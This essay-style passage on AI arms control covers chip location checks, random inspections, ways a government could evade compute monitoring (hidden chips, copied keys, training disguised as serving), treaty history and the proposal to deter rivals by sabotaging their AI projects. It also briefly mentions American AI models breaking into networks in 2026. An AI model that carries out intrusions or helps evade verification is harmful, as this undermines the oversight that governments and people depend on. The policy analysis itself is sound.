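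Large data centres are hard to hide. An advanced AI chip uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so 100,000 of them need about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city. Satellites can spot the power lines and cooling systems. But 10,000 chips need only about 14 megawatts, and an ordinary factory can use that much.

Chips could also help prove their location. An inspector's computer would send the chip a coded message and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a thousandth of a second must come from less than 150 kilometres away. This works only if the chip's secret key is hard to extract. Otherwise, a cheat could put a copy of the key in the right place and move the chip elsewhere.

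It is harder to tell what a chip is doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that each chip occasionally record a fingerprint of the model it was training, and that the developer keep records of the whole training run. Inspectors would then pick chips at random, read their fingerprints and rerun small parts of the training to confirm that the records were accurate.

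Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. If a share f of the registered chips took part in a banned run and inspectors picked n of them at random, their chance of finding at least one would be

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

If one chip in a hundred took part in the run, inspectors who checked 300 chips would detect it 95% of the time. If one in a thousand did, they would detect it 26% of the time, and would need to check about 3,000 chips to reach 95%.

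### How cheating could go unseen

Random checks can't find chips that inspectors don't know about. Suppose training a frontier model takes three months on 100,000 chips, and China has hidden 10,000. Training the same model on the hidden chips would take 30 months, which would give spies and informants plenty of time to find out.

But training methods improve. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, after 16 months the hidden chips could train an equally good model in seven and a half months. A fixed limit would become less effective every year, and inspectors would have to lower it or find smaller and smaller sites.

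A cheater could also disguise training as serving customers, because a model in reinforcement learning spends much of its time attempting tasks, which uses the chips in much the same way. Inspectors who saw enough to tell the difference might also see trade secrets. Neither Anthropic nor DeepSeek would want the other country's officials looking through its records, so the method would need equipment that both sides trusted to report only whether a run broke the rules. Engineers have ideas for such equipment, but no two rival governments have relied on it for AI.

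Some violations of past arms treaties were detected, and others went unnoticed for years. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, but the convention had no inspections, and the Soviets secretly built up a weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Russia admitted this only in 1992. In 1983, American satellites found a huge radar station near Krasnoyarsk that broke a treaty on missile defences, and Moscow eventually conceded the violation. AI research seems closer to the weapons laboratories in how easily it could be hidden, but the data centres for the largest training runs would be harder to hide.

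Governments would need to detect serious breaches of a deal in time to respond, but they wouldn't need to detect every breach. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used this standard. It was meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments could respond if Iran broke the agreement. For AI, the time available would depend on how quickly a secret project could gain a decisive advantage. Satellites, spies and chip inspections might well be enough if that took two years, but probably not if it took two months, in which case Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal of an early treaty would look much stronger.

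### Threatening to hold China back

Better inspections won't produce an agreement if Beijing dislikes the terms. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that China will never agree to a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to hold back Chinese AI development if necessary, and to use that threat to get China to agree to a mutual slowdown.

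Washington already has ways to throttle China's AI development, including chip controls, limits on renting chips and measures against distillation. An example with invented numbers shows how the threat of throttling could work. Each country values its own success at 1, its rival's at 0.5 and a disaster at 0. The chance of disaster is 30% in a race and 10% in a slowdown. If there is no disaster, China has a 40% chance of being first in an ordinary race and a 10% chance if America throttles it.

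| Outcome | China's chance of being first | Value to China | Value to the United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary race | 40% | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Race with China throttled | 10% | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Slowdown that keeps China second | 0% | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Slowdown that keeps the chances as they were | 40% | 0.63 | 0.72 |

China would rather race than accept second place, as Salib and Goldstein expect. Throttling China would make racing worse for it than second place. But China would prefer a fairer slowdown to racing even without a threat, and America would also prefer that slowdown to racing against a throttled China. On these numbers, the terms of an agreement matter at least as much as the pressure on China to accept it.

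The threat also depends on Beijing being worried about AI. If Chinese leaders thought a race brought only a 15% chance of disaster, racing while throttled would be worth 0.47 to them, so they would turn down second place. Convincing Beijing's sceptical advisers that AGI is dangerous might therefore do more to bring about a deal than further chip controls.

A threat helps America bargain only if America can refrain from carrying it out while China cooperates. Congress was about to write tighter chip limits into law in December 2026, and a law is much harder to trade away than a threat. Severe pressure can also provoke the conflict it was meant to avoid. The United States cut off most of Japan's oil in the summer of 1941 to stop its advance in Asia, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. Chip limits differ from an oil embargo, partly because China makes some of its own chips, but a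 government that thinks it is about to fall behind permanently has less to lose by fighting.

Anthropic argues instead that talks with China will go best if democracies have a large lead, and Bessent agrees. The leading side can offer more, such as access to chips, and has less to fear if talks fail, but it may also feel less need to compromise. The two positions involve similar chip controls at first but different offers to China later. Anthropic wants to build the lead and keep it, while Salib and Goldstein would use the threat of a bigger lead to negotiate a slowdown that China could accept.

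### What nuclear arms control suggests

In June 1946, when no other country had a nuclear bomb, the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work. America would give up its bombs once inspections and penalties were in place. The Soviet Union refused because it wanted the bombs destroyed first, and it tested its own three years later. The American monopoly didn't produce a deal, partly because the Soviet Union expected the terms to keep it in the weaker position.

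The 1963 test ban is a better case for Anthropic's view. The United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union when they and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. But the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers the year before, and the treaty did little to slow their arms race. It left out underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on inspections.

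China's response to that treaty supports Salib and Goldstein's argument. Beijing denounced the treaty as an attempt to preserve a nuclear monopoly, and tested its first bomb in October 1964. China has since refused for decades to limit its nuclear forces while America and Russia have many times more warheads. It later agreed to stop testing, but only after it had built a working arsenal.

The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their long-range missiles in 1972, when the two sides were roughly equal. Satellites could count missile silos, so neither country had to let inspectors in. But satellites couldn't see how many warheads each missile carried. The agreement didn't limit warheads, and both countries went on to add thousands. Limits on chips could fail in the same way if labs learned to do much more with each chip.

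The closest precedent for a threat that led to a deal is NATO's response to the new medium-range missiles that the Soviet Union was deploying against Europe. In 1979, the NATO allies announced that they would deploy American ones unless talks removed the need. The talks failed, and the Soviets walked out when the American missiles started to arrive in November 1983. In 1987, the two sides agreed to destroy all their missiles of this kind, 2,692 in total, and to let each other's inspectors watch.

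So a threat can work, but America had to carry it out and then give up its own missiles too. Mikhail Gorbachev's coming to power in 1985 also helped a great deal. The process took eight years and included some of the most dangerous months of the Cold War. If AGI is only a few years away, there may not be time for a similar process.

Chinese officials may draw another lesson from this history, because using the Cold War as a model puts China in the position of the Soviet Union, which lost. Mark Beall, who wrote Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, told a counterpart in Beijing that the superpowers had taken more than a decade to build nuclear coordination after the Cuban crisis. The counterpart replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union."

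This history doesn't support the claim that a large lead is either necessary or sufficient for an agreement. Rivals reached their most useful deals when both were afraid, each could hurt the other, and they had found things they could count. People who think an AI agreement is impossible can point out that nobody has yet found a measure of AI progress as clear as a count of missile silos. That makes a deal on general AI progress unlikely soon, though it doesn't rule out limits on the largest training runs.

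### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a way to stop a rival without a treaty. If one country tried to use AI to dominate the world, others would sabotage its project before it succeeded. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, and say great powers are already in this situation.

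All three writers had a stake in the subject. Hendrycks runs the non-profit Center for AI Safety and was advising xAI and Scale AI. Wang led Scale AI at the time. Schmidt has invested in AI and military drones. Even so, the paper is less hawkish than Wang's newspaper advertisement about winning the "AI war". It warns against an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because China would have strong reason to sabotage it.

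The sabotage would escalate in steps:

1. Spies find out what the rival's labs are doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly damage a training run, for example by corrupting the model or its data.
3. If that fails, open cyberattacks disable data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. As a last resort, missiles or bombs destroy the data centres.

Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that nobody would need to go far, because a government that expected its project to fail wouldn't start it. To make deterrence more stable, they want governments to tell each other in advance how they would respond, build data centres far from cities, and agree on which projects are harmless. They also suggest inspections, perhaps done by AI so that people learn fewer secrets. The rest of their strategy deals with keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and making more chips in America.

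The comparison with nuclear deterrence is looser than the name suggests. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, which is unmistakable. Sabotage must happen before the rival succeeds, so leaders have to act on a guess about what an unfinished AI project might soon do.

It may also have to come again and again. Suppose a project needs W months of work, each attack sets it back by d months, and attacks come every t months. The project then takes

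$$T = \frac{Wt}{t - d}$$

months. A 12-month project that loses two months to each attack takes 18 months if attacks come every six months, 24 if they come every four, and 36 if they come every three. It never finishes if they come every two. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and carried on. Sabotage can buy time, but a determined country usually tries again and learns to protect itself.

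### Objections to sabotage, and the replies

Critics object that nobody knows where the red line is. AI takes over research gradually, so there is no single day when an ordinary company's work becomes a bid for world domination. If governments draw the line too early, they will attack commercial labs, and if they draw it too late, they will attack after the rival has already won.

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered their critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They point to AI that carries out AI research without people as the clearest danger sign, and expect governments to work out the details over time. Cold War red lines were often vague too. The reply is fair, but it creates a problem for American companies, because OpenAI's plan to automate its own research puts the United States closer to such a red line than China is.

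Another objection is that a country could hide its project or spread it over many sites, and bombing a data centre doesn't destroy a finished model if a copy exists elsewhere. Supporters reply that the biggest projects are hard to hide because they need huge numbers of chips and thousands of people, who send messages, talk to suppliers and can be bribed. That seems right for now. But detection depends on labs staying easy to spy on, while Aschenbrenner, Anthropic and many American officials want to lock them down. A perfectly secure American lab would protect the country's secrets, but Beijing could assume the worst because it couldn't see what the lab was doing.

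The most serious objection is that sabotage could escalate, because a government whose power station has just failed can't easily tell a limited strike on AI from the start of a war. The attack might also cut power to hospitals. Hendrycks and his co-authors respond that sabotage can begin with small, secret acts, and that advance warnings and remote data centres would limit the damage. They add that governments will consider sabotage anyway if they fear for their survival, so it is better to make it predictable.

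That last point is hard to dismiss. Both countries already break into each other's networks, and Trump said after the May summit that Xi had talked to him about American attacks on China. But AI makes such attacks harder to interpret. After the American models' break-ins in the summer of 2026, an official in Beijing couldn't be sure whether a strange intrusion was sabotage or an accident. The incident channel would help only if Chinese officials believed what American officials told them.

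An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, rejects deterrence altogether. It argues that the advantage of reaching AGI first is so large that each side will release an unfinished and unsafe system to beat the other. On this view, the risk of extinction doesn't deter anyone, because everyone shares it and only the winner gains the advantage. The argument holds only if being first is worth nearly everything, and James Fearon's case that nuclear forces would survive AGI gives good reasons to doubt that. If being first is worth less, countries also have less reason to bomb each other's data centres.

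Sabotage would work better as a penalty for breaking an agreement than as a substitute for one. Inspectors could tell each side when the other had broken the terms, so neither would have to rely on rumours from spies, and a government that cheated would know it might lose its data centres. Without inspections, each government would have to decide alone, secretly and quickly, whether to attack a nuclear power. So far Trump and Xi have agreed to warn each other about accidents, but they have not agreed on which AI projects either would regard as a threat.
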